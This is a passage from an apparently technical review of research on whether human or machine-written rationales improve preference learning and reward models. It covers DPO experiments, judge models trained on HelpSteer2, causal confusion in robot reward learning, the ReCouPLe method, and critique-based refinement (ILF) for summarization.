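Just and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for rationales. Let S stand for the prompt and both answers, Z for the choice and R for the rationale. They first study I(Z; R | S), which is how much the rationale reduces uncertainty about the choice for someone who has already read the prompt and answers. To calculate it, they represent the rationale only by which answer it supports.

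In the earlier example, A has a 73% chance of winning, which leaves 0.84 bits of uncertainty. A rationale that always supports the winner removes all of it. One that supports the winner nine times in ten removes 0.43 bits, and one that supports either answer at random removes none. But the sentence "The first answer is better" would also remove all 0.84 bits, even though it gives no reason and only repeats the choice already in the training data.

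The next step concerns how many comparisons a model needs. Models usually do better on their training data than on new data, and the researchers derive upper limits on that gap for n comparisons:

- Without rationales: gap ≤ √((2c²/n) × (I(θ; Z) + I(θ; S | Z)))
- With rationales: gap ≤ √((2c²/n) × (I(θ; Z) + δ + η))

Here θ stands for the trained weights and c for the spread of the loss. I(θ; Z) is how much the weights retain about the choices, which Just and colleagues expect to be similar with and without rationales. I(θ; S | Z) is how much more the weights retain about particular prompts and answers, including irrelevant details. With rationales, two constants, η and δ, replace this second term. η limits how much the rationale contains besides the choice, and δ limits how much the weights retain about the prompts and answers beyond what the choice and the rationale contain. If rationales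 reduce the sum in brackets to a third of its size, a third as many comparisons give the same limit.

The argument holds only if both constants are small, and the researchers only partly justify this for δ. Again, η tends to be small when a rationale contains little beyond the verdict, and a rater's four-sentence account of what went wrong in one answer would make it large. The theorem also describes a model that reads the rationale before predicting the choice, but the loss trains a model to write the rationale after the choice. The threefold saving is therefore an experimental result that the theorem doesn't predict.

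### Results with machine-written rationales

The experiments were small, and language models wrote all the rationales. The models had 7 or 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and trained on at most 12,000 comparisons from either of two public datasets, Orca DPO Pairs and UltraFeedback. In the main runs, Mistral-7B-Instruct trained on rationales it had written beforehand. GPT-4o then judged its answers to 512 test prompts against those of other models. GPT-4 had also rated the original answers in UltraFeedback, so the experiments on that dataset used no human judgments at any stage.

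On the Orca dataset, plain DPO needed about 9,000 comparisons to win around 60% of contests against a model that had only learned to imitate the chosen answers. With rationales, 3,000 comparisons were enough, and more data raised the win rate above 66%. In direct contests, a model trained with rationales on only 1,000 comparisons beat, on average, a plain DPO model trained on 11,000. Rationales also helped a second training method, ORPO, winning 55% of contests to the plain version's 43%. For another model, Zephyr-7B, the benefit depended on the type of rationale. It won 55 to 58% of contests against plain DPO with general rationales, but only drew with detailed ones.

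Some of the gain may come from shorter answers. On Orca, the model trained with rationales wrote answers less than a fifth as long as plain DPO's, and GPT-4o was told to choose the more "helpful, harmless, and concise" response. Length is less likely to explain the results on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark that can correct for it. There, rationales again raised the win rates of a Mistral and a Llama model above those of plain DPO, with answers of almost exactly the same length. Rationales also improved accuracy on a set of trivia questions, by 0.8 points over plain DPO when the training data was Orca and by 1.6 points when it was UltraFeedback.

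Just and colleagues also corrupted the rationales to test whether their content mattered. When they shuffled the rationales so that each described a different pair, the resulting model won less than 1% of contests against one trained on the originals. When they reversed the meaning of each rationale, the model won 10% and lost 87%. Fluent text alone is therefore not enough. But these runs do not measure how much a correct rationale adds, because mismatched text may itself do damage by training a model to write things unrelated to its prompt.

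The model learned faster from rationales written in general terms than from ones that cited details of the answers. The researchers suggest this is because general rationales mention the same few qualities, such as clarity and directness, across many examples. If so, the model may have learned a few broad preferences sooner, rather than the particular reasons behind individual choices.

### Results with human-written rationales

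HelpSteer2-Preference made it possible to test rationales written by people. Wang and colleagues used it to train Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct as a judge that read a prompt and two responses, wrote out a rater's reasons, and then stated in a sentence which response was better. For comparison, they trained the same model to output only the number of the better response.

They tested the results on RewardBench, a collection of 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. Its four categories carry equal weight. Chat contrasts good answers with bad ones, Chat-Hard contrasts great answers with good ones, Safety covers when to refuse a request, and Reasoning contrasts correct with incorrect mathematics and code.

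| What the model learned to produce | Overall | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The number of the better response | 90.0 | 96.1 | 80.0 | 93.1 | 90.9 |
| The verdict sentence | 88.4 | 96.4 | 78.7 | 93.4 | 85.3 |
| Reasons, then verdict; up to three rationales per pair | 88.1 | 94.4 | 82.2 | 90.9 | 84.9 |
| Reasons, then verdict; one rationale per pair | 86.1 | 96.1 | 71.7 | 89.5 | 87.2 |
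| Nothing (the model before this training) | 84.0 | 97.2 | 70.2 | 82.8 | 86.0 |
| A Bradley-Terry score (best reward model) | 94.1 | 97.5 | 85.7 | 95.1 | 98.1 |

Training on rationales improved the original model, but training on the bare label improved it more. Training on the verdict sentence gave a result between the two, and about half of these sentences already include a short reason introduced by "because". Wang and colleagues think that the model can learn why one answer is better without being given a reason, and that this works better than tying the choice to a human explanation. They also warn that the dataset has only about 6,600 tasks and that raters wrote in free form, so a larger dataset or more structured guidance could lead to a different conclusion.

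The results by category complicate this explanation. Most of the overall gap comes from Reasoning, where the model with full rationales scores 6 points lower than the model with only the label. Across the other three categories, it scores only 0.6 points lower, and on Chat-Hard it scores 2.2 points higher. Wang and colleagues describe Chat-Hard as the closest match to the purpose of their data, and suspect that reasons from general conversations do not extend easily to code or mathematics. So human rationales may have helped with judgments like the ones they explained. The evidence for this is thin, because the researchers reported the checkpoint from each training run that did best on RewardBench, and differences of a point or two could be chance.

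The Bradley-Terry model's lead has more to do with its format than with rationales. A judge model has to assess two answers and compare them, which Wang and colleagues consider harder than scoring each answer separately. The best reward model also benefited from separate helpfulness ratings and a final adjustment of its weights. Reward models trained from scratch on the comparisons alone scored between 91.5 and 92.7, still above every judge model in the experiment.

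### When an explanation contains something new

Hase and Bansal (2021), in *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?*, distinguish three roles for an explanation in training. It can be a target, which the model learns to write; an input, which the model reads before predicting; or a prior, which restricts what the model may learn, as in Zaidan and colleagues' experiment with highlighted film reviews. In any role, an explanation can help by supplying information the model lacks or by specifying the task more closely.

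Hase and Bansal review several studies that trained text classification models to write explanations as well as labels, including Camburu and colleagues' work on e-SNLI, and report that none improved label accuracy. They find it surprising, and possibly concerning, that a model can learn to write coherent explanations without this affecting how well it does the task.

To find out when explanations do help, they built an artificial task in which each example is a row of 20 integers. In a row that begins "962 1", the 962 refers to a hidden rule, (80, 40, 17, 27), and the 1 selects the rule's first pair. The label is then 1 if the row contains more 80s than 40s. A 2 would have selected 17 and 27. The explanation gives the hidden rule and its reference number.

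Explanations helped the language model RoBERTa only when it could not easily infer their content. With 500 rules and ten training examples for each, it reached only about 62% accuracy without explanations, but above 98% when it could look up explanations from earlier examples. Training on ten times as many examples without explanations raised accuracy to only 87%. When there were just a few rules, the model worked them out from the examples and did as well without explanations as with them.

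The model also had to be able to use the explanations. Without the reference number that links a new row to earlier explanations, accuracy fell from 98.6% to 54.7%. In another version, where the relevant and irrelevant pairs always pointed to the same label during training, explanations failed to teach the model which pair to count, even when they contained only the relevant pair. Hase and Bansal caution that people may read such an explanation as an instruction, although it only adds two integers to the end of the model's input row.

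On three real datasets, including e-SNLI, looking up explanations did not improve results. The researchers suggest that at least one of the conditions for success in the artificial task does not hold there. A model may already have learned the information in the explanations, or the explanation of one example may not apply to others.

This framework makes the contrast between the two preference studies more puzzling. In Just and colleagues' main runs, Mistral wrote its own rationales, so they could not contain knowledge that Mistral lacked, except for the choice itself. The HelpSteer2-Preference raters had instructions to search the internet when they were unsure of a fact, so their rationales could contain such knowledge. If new information mattered most, the human rationales should have helped more than Mistral's.

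### How the reason enters the loss

The training objective is a better explanation. In *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding*, Shi, Bian and colleagues (2025) varied the objective while keeping the source of the rationales the same. They collected 34 Chinese datasets for tasks such as classifying topics and detecting an author's stance, and had a large commercial model write a rationale for each training example. They then trained smaller models in five ways. The table shows average accuracy on five tasks for the smallest model, which had half a billion parameters.

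| Training method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Label only | 73.4% |
| Rationale, then label | 61.3% |
| Label, then rationale | 68.1% |
| Label and rationale as separate examples, one shared average loss | 70.5% |
| Label and rationale as separate examples, each with its own average loss | 77.0% |

Three of the four methods with rationales did worse than the label alone. Shi and colleagues attribute this to averaging the training loss over all tokens. If a label has 2 tokens and its rationale has 98, the label gets only 2% of the weight, so the model can reach a low loss while learning little about the label. Averaging the label and rationale losses separately keeps the label at full weight however long the rationale is.

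Wang and colleagues' judge model resembles the second row, since it was trained with one standard loss to write a rationale of about 100 words and then a short verdict. Just and colleagues' loss resembles the last row, because it has a separate term for the choice. Shi and colleagues found both a loss and a gain with rationales from a single source, which suggests that the human authorship of the HelpSteer2-Preference rationales may not have been the problem. But their tasks have fixed labels, and judging two open-ended answers may be different. Training on the human rationales with Just and colleagues' loss would test this directly, but nobody appears to have published such an experiment.

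The effect of model size is harder to assess. A 70-billion-parameter model has probably already learned more of what a rater's rationale would contain than a 7-billion-parameter model has, which would make rationales less useful to Wang and colleagues. But Shi and colleagues also found that writing a rationale before the label made small models perform worse and began to help as models grew, which would favour the larger model. Neither preference study covered a wide enough range of sizes to separate these effects.

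The two studies also measured different things. Just and colleagues tested whether a model wrote better answers, while Wang and colleagues tested whether a model could recognize better answers. Rationales that mention clarity and directness could improve a model's writing without making it better at judging mathematical proofs.

### Later evidence

Work since 2025 supports the view that the benefit depends on the task and the method. Zhu, Xu and colleagues found in *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets* (2025) that training on rationales sometimes made models perform worse and sometimes made them more reliable, and that task difficulty drove both effects. Shi and colleagues report large gains on kinds of task absent from training, where models trained with rationales rivalled others ten times their size. This is some evidence that rationales help with transfer, although these rationales too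 were machine-written.

Researchers have mostly stopped training judge models to imitate raters' text. For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model that writes a critique before it gives a score. The training failed with an ordinary Llama model and worked only with a model that had already learned to reason at length. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) reports better results from rewarding a judge model for matching human rationales as well as for choosing correctly.

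Other projects use machine-written rationales to get more out of existing comparisons. *GRAM-R²* (2025) trained a model on about 40,500 examples with rationales, then used it to write rationales for comparisons that had none. The paper notes that learning to explain a given judgment takes much less data than learning to make it. A convincing rationale for a known choice is therefore weak evidence that a model could have made the choice itself. *RationalRewards* (2026) applies a similar method to images. A model with 32 billion parameters wrote rationales for existing preferences, and the researchers kept the 72% that passed a check for consistency with the recorded choice. They report using 10 to 20 times less data and attribute this to knowledge that the rationales pass on from the larger model. That knowledge is new to the learner, but it doesn't come from the people who made the choices.

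Training can also use a reason without using its wording. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026) uses justifications to grade the preference label more finely, between 0 and 1, and trains a reward model on that number. The justification changes how strong a preference the reward model learns, but the model never receives the reason for that preference.

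*Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests a version of its method with no reasons, only a regularization term, which restrains what a model can learn. The earlier preference studies lacked this control. Three people compared the behaviour of trained agents without knowing which method had produced it. Adding reasons to the ordinary preference loss raised the share of comparisons an agent won from 33.1% to 65.4% in one setting and from 23.1% to 66.6% in another. The regularized version without reasons won 68.3% and 81.8%, and the full method, with both, won 67.2% and 80.0%. Reasons therefore helped the plain loss a lot but did not improve the regularized one. Just and colleagues' gains may have a similar source, since their main baseline was plain DPO. It got worse with more data on UltraFeedback, which they attribute partly to overfitting.

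## Can a stated reason stop a reward model from relying on the wrong feature?

Most experiments on rationales so far measured whether a model improved overall. Rationales may be more useful for the narrower job of helping a reward model identify which feature a rater cared about when the comparisons don't make that clear. Researchers have tested this mainly on simulated robots, because in a simulation they can set the true reason and check whether the model has learned it.

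### The large red box

*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot arm that has to pick up a box big enough to store toys. Every comparison shows a large red box and a small blue one, and the rater always prefers the large red one. A reward model can fit these choices perfectly by relying on colour. If it later has to compare a large blue box with a small red one, it may score the small red box higher.

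Some invented numbers show how this happens. Let the score be a × size + b × redness, where size is 1 for a large box and 0 for a small one, and redness is 1 for a red box and 0 for a blue one. A model with a weight of 0.2 on size and 0.8 on redness scores a large red box 1 point above a small blue one, so the Bradley-Terry formula gives the rater's choice a probability of 73%. When a large blue box is compared with a small red one, the difference is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, and the large box's probability is 35%. Training on more comparisons of the first kind can make this worse. If it triples both weights, the probability rises to 95% for the large red box but falls to 14% for the large blue one.

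Researchers call this reliance on a spurious feature causal confusion. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied it in three simulated tasks. For each task, they used a known true reward to generate 52,326 comparisons and trained a reward model on them. They then trained one robot on the learned reward and another on the true reward.

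| Task | Reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons | Success of robot trained on learned reward | Success of robot trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feed a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward scored the worse robot above the better one, so the fault was in the reward rather than the robot's training. The reaching arm folded up and spun because fast rotation was slightly correlated with high reward in the training data. Optimization had pushed the robot into situations that no comparison covered. A held-out test drawn from the same kind of data cannot reveal this problem. When the researchers added noise to the preferences, some reward models with 99.5% validation accuracy produced worse behaviour than others with 98.5%.

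A stated reason might not have fixed the feeding robot's reward model. In nearly all the training examples, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, so the model learned to reward a smaller signed difference between the positions of the spoon and the mouth, instead of a smaller distance. The reward kept rising as the spoon passed the patient's mouth and went behind the head. Deleting irrelevant inputs did not help, because the model was already using a relevant input in the wrong way. A rationale such as "the spoon is closer to the mouth" would name the right property without specifying how to measure it.

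For inputs that really are irrelevant, Tien and colleagues suggest asking people which features matter.

### Asking which feature mattered

Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, had already tried this with a simulated car. Their program showed a person two ways of driving, asked which was better, and then asked which of seven features, such as speed or distance from other cars, was most responsible for the choice. They model the answer as

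P(person names feature f) = exp(β × w(f) × d(f)) / sum of the same expression over all features

Here w(f) is the weight the person gives the feature, d(f) is how much the two options differ on it, and β is how reliably the person identifies the feature that mattered.

Suppose the program is choosing between two accounts of the box rater, one with the weights above (0.2 on size and 0.8 on redness) and one with them reversed. Both predict the recorded choice with 73% probability, so the comparison leaves each account at 50%, however often the rater repeats it. With β = 1, a rater who cares mostly about size names size as the reason 65% of the time, and one who cares mostly about redness does so 35% of the time. One answer of "size" raises the probability of the account that favors size from 50% to 65%, and five such answers raise it to 95%.

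Basu and colleagues had ten students answer 20 comparison questions about their own driving preferences and 20 that also asked about features. In ten new situations, the students preferred the car trained with feature questions to the one trained on comparisons alone 74% of the time. Some of this gain may come from the pairs the students compared rather than from their reasons. For questions that included features, the program tended to select pairs that differed in only a few respects, which people in a pilot study judged more reliably.

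Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, also draw conclusions from what people leave out. They reason that someone who explains a choice of mushroom by its colour and shape implies that its weight did not matter. Their program swaps the values of the unmentioned features between the two options and keeps the recorded choice. If the box rater says "it is larger", the program adds a comparison in which a large blue box beats a small red one. The model that relies on redness has a penalty of 0.31 on the original comparison and 1.04 on the new one, and the combined penalty is lowest when redness has no weight. With five unmentioned features, swapping every combination can turn one comparison into 32.

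The method also asks which option is better on each feature and adds those answers to the loss. In simulations with mushrooms that had six features, it needed fewer examples than comparisons alone, and its advantage was largest when only one feature mattered. It also did better with real descriptions from an earlier flight-booking study, which GPT-4 converted into a list of the relevant features. In a final experiment, 36 people judged mushrooms, 12 for each type of question, and the method again performed best. But the researchers had given them formulas for calculating how tasty a mushroom was, so they were explaining a rule they had been taught rather than their own taste.

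Both methods need a list of features in advance. With that list, a program might not need a reason at all. If it detected that size and colour had never varied separately, it could show the rater a large blue box and a small red one and ask for a choice. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) takes this approach, choosing the next comparison based on signs that the data leave a feature underspecified. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), the robot instead describes in words the feature it is uncertain about and asks people to demonstrate what they want.

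### How ReCouPLe uses a sentence

Hwang and colleagues' method, ReCouPLe, replaces the list of features with a sentence. It works on trajectories, which are sequences of a robot's states and actions, and has five steps:

1. A language model with fixed weights converts the task description and the reason into vectors, or lists of numbers.
2. A trainable encoder converts each trajectory into a vector of the same length. The trajectory's score is the dot product of its vector with the task's vector: multiply the matching entries and add the results.
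3. The method splits the trajectory's vector in two. If v is that vector and u is the reason's vector, the part along the reason is ((v · u) / (u · u)) × u. The remainder is orthogonal to the reason, or at right angles to it.
4. Each part has its own score, and the two scores add up to the total.
5. Training makes the score along the reason predict the rater's choice through the Bradley-Terry formula, and restrains the orthogonal score.

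In a toy version with two numbers per vector, the large red box is (0.2, 0.8), the small blue box is (0, 0), the task is (1, 1) and the reason is (1, 0). The large red box then scores 1, with 0.2 from the part of its vector along the reason and 0.8 from the part orthogonal to it.

ReCouPLe has two ways to restrain the orthogonal score. The equality version penalizes the squared gap between the two trajectories' orthogonal scores, which pushes them to be equal. The inequality version allows a gap but pushes it to be smaller than the gap along the reason, by applying the Bradley-Terry penalty to the difference between the two gaps. It also adds an ordinary penalty on the total score. The table divides the same total gap in three ways. All three give the rater's choice a probability of 73%, so ordinary training would not distinguish between them.

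| Gap along the reason | Orthogonal gap | Penalty for the reason's prediction | Equality penalty | Inequality penalty, before the ordinary term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 1.04 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.37 | 0.04 | 0.44 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0.31 | 0 | 0.31 |

A further term stops the score along the reason from making up all of the total, so the orthogonal part can still represent things that both trajectories need, such as how to grip a box.

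None of these penalties ties the sentence to actual size. The reason's vector comes from text alone, and the encoder can learn to represent any feature along it. If every large cube in training is red, the encoder can represent redness in the direction of "the cube is larger" and still satisfy every loss term. Adding a task where the reason is the same but the larger cube is blue makes this shortcut harder, because redness in that direction would favour the wrong cube. Hwang and colleagues' colour experiments all include such a task.

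### Colour-swapped cubes

The first experiment used four tasks in ManiSkill, a robot simulator. The robot had to pick up, push, place or pull the larger of two cubes. In training, the larger cube was always red for picking and pulling and always blue for placing and pushing. Each comparison paired a trajectory that handled the larger cube with one that handled the smaller. Models that received the scene as numbers had 1,000 comparisons per task, and models that received camera images had 500. The test then swapped the colours, which makes it a feature test in the sense used earlier.

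Two of the three baselines used comparisons alone, one with a separate model for each task and one with a single model for all tasks. The third adapted Peng and colleagues' method by adding a loss that made the chosen trajectory match the reason better than the rejected one did, but it did not split the vector. The table shows how often each model ranked the correct trajectory higher after the swap. The first three columns of results come from models that received the cubes' colours, sizes and positions as numbers, and the last comes from models that received camera images. The four-task columns are averages.

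| Model | Two tasks: pick | Two tasks: place | Four tasks | Four tasks, from images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons, one model per task | 54.0% | 83.0% | 80.6% | 32.3% |
| Comparisons, shared model | 60.0% | 82.0% | 86.4% | 70.5% |
| Adapted feature preferences | 62.0% | 80.0% | 85.0% | 88.9% |
| ReCouPLe, equality | 82.0% | 94.0% | 87.8% | 98.5% |
| ReCouPLe, inequality | 63.3% | 80.7% | 81.9% | 98.5% |

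With two tasks, the equality version beat the shared model by 17 points on average. With four, its lead shrank to less than 2 points, and the inequality version did worse than the shared model. The extra tasks probably varied colour enough for the shared model to work out much of the answer without reasons. Reasons made a much larger difference with images, where models were more prone to relying on colour. A model trained only on pulling cubes picked the right trajectory in 5% of image tests after the swap.

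Most of ReCouPLe's advantage came from restraining the orthogonal score. Without that restraint, average accuracy fell from 87.2% to 72.6% with two tasks and from 87.8% to 74.5% with four. Rewarding a model for using the stated reason therefore helped little unless training also discouraged it from using other features.

The equality version also did well with less data. It still reached 78.3% on picking when only a quarter of the comparisons had a reason. With 200 comparisons per task and a reason for each, it reached 73.3% on picking, compared with 69.3% for the shared model with 2,000 comparisons and no reasons. On placing, though, that shared model was 2 points ahead.

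A program, rather than a person, attached the reason "the cube is larger" to every comparison in this experiment. The task descriptions, which every shared model received, already said "larger cube", so the reason added no information. The gain came from how the method used the sentence. When the researchers replaced it with 16 paraphrases per task, some of which mentioned colour, such as "red cube is larger", the equality version's accuracy on picking rose from 82.0% to 86.7%, so that version did not depend on one exact wording.

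### Transfer to a new task

The second experiment tested whether reasons learned on some tasks help with a new one. Hwang and colleagues trained on three tasks from Meta-World, another robot simulator: pushing a puck to a goal, pushing it past a wall, and lifting it over a wall. Each task had 2,000 comparisons. The new task was to lift the puck to a goal with no wall.

The simulator's own reward determined which trajectory was better. This reward is a sum of components, such as grip and progress towards the goal. A program chose one component as the reason, favouring those that contributed most to the difference in reward. For example, if three components contributed 2, 1 and 0 points to the difference, it would pick them 67%, 24% and 9% of the time. The reasons come from a list of 15 fixed sentences, although the paper describes them as free-form. Four of the 15 apply to the new task, and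 two of those four also appeared in training.

| Model | Push | Push past wall | Lift over wall | New task: lift, no wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons, shared model | 87.3% | 89.3% | 57.7% | 54.7% |
| Adapted feature preferences | 87.0% | 90.0% | 64.7% | 55.3% |
| ReCouPLe, equality | 86.3% | 84.3% | 65.0% | 66.3% |
| ReCouPLe, inequality | 89.3% | 82.3% | 65.7% | 62.7% |

On the new task, the shared model barely beat chance, while the equality version was right about two thirds of the time. Robots trained with ReCouPLe's rewards also performed up to twice as well. But both versions lost 5 to 7 points on pushing past the wall, and each task had only 100 test comparisons, so small differences mean little. This is a modest success on the transfer test, between tasks that share a puck, a goal and some sentences.

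A final experiment combined varied reasons with a misleading background colour. For pushing, preferred trajectories had a blue background and rejected ones a grey background, and the researchers reversed this for pushing past a wall. After they swapped the colours, the shared model was right in 36.7% of cases for pushing and 22.7% for pushing past a wall. The equality version was right in 71.3% and 76.0%, and the inequality version in 79.3% and 90.0%. This fits Hwang and colleagues' expectation that the inequality, which is the looser constraint, works better when many reasons apply.

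The studies differ considerably in how much they show about human reasons:

| Study | Form of the reason | Source of the reasons | Whose preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basu and colleagues | One feature from a list of seven | Simulation, then 10 students | The students' own |
| Peng and colleagues | Description of the features that mattered | Simulation, an earlier dataset of human descriptions, and study participants | Scoring rules set by researchers |
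| Hwang and colleagues | A sentence | One fixed sentence and its paraphrases, or a program's choice from a fixed list | The simulator's |

### Incomplete and wrong reasons

People rarely list everything that mattered to them. Suppose a rater prefers a box because it is large and sturdy but mentions only its size. ReCouPLe's equality version would then penalize a difference in sturdiness just as it penalizes a difference in colour. Peng and colleagues' method would add a comparison in which a large, flimsy box beats a small, sturdy one, which the rater might reject. They assume that an unmentioned feature is irrelevant only for the values in that comparison, which limits the damage, but even this assumption is false here. The inequality version still lets sturdiness affect the score, as long as it counts for less than size. Hwang and colleagues used incomplete reasons like this in their second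 experiment, where each sentence named only one of the reward's several components. They suggest that the equality version may have overpenalized real differences there.

Basu and colleagues simulated people who often named the wrong feature. As the answers became more random, the benefit shrank until the method did about as well as comparisons alone. Letting the simulated people say "I don't know" helped. For one set of true weights, the program after 40 questions placed a probability of 0.8 on weights close to the truth with this option, compared with 0.6 without it.

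Consistent mistakes do not cancel out as random ones tend to. If colour attracts the rater but she always says "size", five answers lead the program to assign a 95% probability to her caring mostly about size, as they would if size really were her motive. Whether this is a failure depends on what developers want the model to learn. The program has inferred the wrong motive and will predict her choices badly when a large blue box appears. But if size is what matters for storing toys, it has learned the better standard. None of the three methods can distinguish an honest but mistaken rationale from an accurate one. Hwang and colleagues assume that reasons are reliable and do not report a test with wrong ones.

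### Evidence from language models

Language-model reward models have a similar weakness. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested it by changing one feature of an answer at a time, for example by padding a concise answer with redundant phrases. On average, these features correlated positively with the models' preferences (+0.36) and slightly negatively with people's (−0.12).

Several methods reduce a reward model's reliance on the wrong features without asking anyone for a reason. In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a decoder to reconstruct the intent of a prompt from an answer. They used the decoder's errors to steer the reward model towards features that depend on the prompt, and away from length and flattery, which can occur in an answer to any prompt. Accuracy on RewardBench rose from 83.22% to 86.83%.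 *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) aims to separate spurious from genuine factors statistically. To justify collecting rationales for this purpose, researchers would have to show that rationales provide a benefit beyond that of such methods.

The closest evidence on rationales comes from language models that classify text, and it is mixed. Katakkar, Yoo and colleagues (2021), in *Practical Benefits of Feature Feedback Under Distribution Shift*, found that highlighted evidence hardly changed accuracy on familiar kinds of reviews but improved it significantly on unfamiliar ones, though it did not help on every task they tried. The difference between familiar and unfamiliar reviews fits Tien and colleagues' finding that a model can rely on the wrong feature and still do well on a familiar test set. It also suggests that some earlier studies may have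 missed the benefit of rationales by testing on familiar data.

Training a model to write free-text rationales has a less consistent effect. *Explanation-based Finetuning Makes Models More Robust to Spurious Cues* (Ludan, Meng and colleagues, 2023) reports a benefit. Ross (2022), in *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested models of six sizes on cases where a shortcut gives the wrong answer. Training on human-written rationales could improve robustness when there was little data but tended to reduce it when there was more. One possible explanation, suggested by ReCouPLe's results without its restraint, is that a model can learn to produce the stated reason while still using the shortcut for its answer.

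Nobody appears to have published the equivalent of the colour-swap experiment for a language-model reward model with reasons from real raters. One obstacle, according to Peng and colleagues, is that a program can swap the colours of two boxes far more easily than the toxicity of two texts. But the padded answers in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* show that researchers can vary at least some features of text separately. If a rater says that an answer is "more accurate", a language model could lengthen the rejected answer without correcting it, and the resulting pair would penalize a reward model that relies on length.

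## How does a written critique become a better answer to train on?

A language model uses the critique to rewrite the answer, and developers then train on the new answer as they would on any other example, so a critique can influence training without appearing in the loss. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) gives a simple example. The task was to describe the setting of a story about a quiet king who takes the narrator on adventures. The original answer placed the story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique was "The answer should mention that the setting is a video game." The rewritten answer put the kingdom in Minecraft and changed almost nothing else.

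Scheurer, Campos and colleagues turned such rewriting into a training method in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), using 100 critiques that they wrote themselves. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023), they tried the method with thousands of critiques from paid raters and named it imitation learning from language feedback (ILF).

### From critique to training example

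Both studies used posts from the discussion site Reddit, which a model had to summarize. In the 2023 version, ILF has five steps:

1. A language model writes a summary of a post.
2. A rater reads the post and the summary and writes a critique.
3. A language model receives the post, the summary and the critique, and writes five refinements.
4. A language model scores each refinement. The program asks it whether the new summary incorporates the feedback, and takes the probability of "yes" as a share of the combined probability of "yes" and "no". It averages this share over five wordings of the question and keeps the refinement with the highest average.
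5. A model trains to produce the chosen refinement from the post alone.

Developers can then collect critiques of the new model's summaries and start again.

The training example in step 5 contains the post and the revised summary. It omits the original summary and the critique, so the finished model doesn't need a critique when people use it.

The method works only if the model in step 3 can follow a critique. Scheurer and colleagues tested this by asking models to remove particular insults from a sentence and change nothing else. The largest GPT-3 models, with 175 billion parameters, produced exactly the right sentence 36 to 39% of the time. Models with 6.7 billion parameters or fewer did so at most about 8% of the time. For the summarization experiments, the researchers therefore used FeedME, a large GPT-3 model that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, to produce the original summaries,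 the refinements and the scores. OpenAI did not let outsiders train FeedME further, so they trained plain GPT-3 on the results.

### The Bayesian reading

Scheurer and colleagues interpret ILF as Bayesian inference, which uses evidence to revise a set of starting probabilities. Here the starting probabilities are the ones the model gives to possible summaries, and the evidence is that a summary is good. By Bayes' rule,

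P(summary, given that it is good) ∝ P(summary) × P(good, given the summary)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". Suppose the model leaves out the main point of a post 90% of the time, and that people approve of 10% of those summaries and 90% of the complete ones. The two products are 0.9 × 0.1 and 0.1 × 0.9, both 0.09. Half of the good summaries are therefore complete, and a model that learned from this evidence would write complete summaries 50% of the time instead of 10%. Earlier work had shown that RLHF with a penalty for drifting from the starting model has the same form, with the reward model's score in place of people's approval.

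No program can list every possible summary and do this multiplication, so ILF alternates between searching for good summaries and training a model to write them. The critique speeds up the search. In the example, the model writes a complete summary only once in ten tries, but it may do so nearly every time after reading that the main point is missing.

This search also biases the sample, because a refinement's chance of turning up depends on the refining model's habits as well as on its quality. The standard correction gives each refinement a weight:

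weight = probability under the ideal distribution / probability that the search produces it

Each refinement should be weighted by its quality divided by the probability that the search produces it. If two refinements are equally good, but the search produces one with a probability of 0.08 and the other with a probability of 0.02, the rarer one should count four times as much. Scheurer and colleagues cannot calculate this probability, because they would have to sum over every original summary and every critique that might have led to the refinement. They instead assume that it is the same for all refinements, and argue that good critiques make all of them equally good draws.

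Step 4 is hard to reconcile with that argument, because if all five refinements were equally good, there would be no reason to pick the best one. The assumption also removes the correction for the refining model's habits. If that model tends to use certain phrases or longer sentences, these enter the training data along with whatever the rater asked for.

### Summaries of Reddit posts

For each of 5,000 posts, the same rater compared two summaries, critiqued a third and wrote an ideal summary of at most 48 tokens. The critique had to address only the most important shortcoming. Collecting this data and running the later evaluations cost $40,000. Scheurer and colleagues could then compare the three kinds of human input on the same posts. They had people rank each model's summaries of 698 new posts alongside human-written ones, and counted how often each model's summary beat the human one.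 They did this twice, with different sets of models.

| Source of the summary | Wins against human summaries, main evaluation | Wins, separate evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| FeedME | 22.5% | |
| GPT-3 trained on FeedME's original summaries | 27.3% | |
| GPT-3 trained on human summaries | 28.9% | 35.4% |
| GPT-3 trained on refinements (ILF) | 31.3% | 36.0% |
| FeedME, best of 64 according to a reward model | | 45.1% |
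| ILF, best of 64 according to a reward model | | 50.8% |

The ILF model beat the one trained on human summaries by 2.4 points in one evaluation and 0.6 in the other, but each figure has a standard error of nearly 2 points, so it is safer to say that the two did equally well. Even that is surprising, because people liked the human summaries much more than the refinements. Scheurer and colleagues suggest that refinements are easier to imitate because they are closer to what GPT-3 would write anyway. But they also found that training on refinements moved GPT-3 further from its starting point than training on human summaries did, which complicates this explanation.

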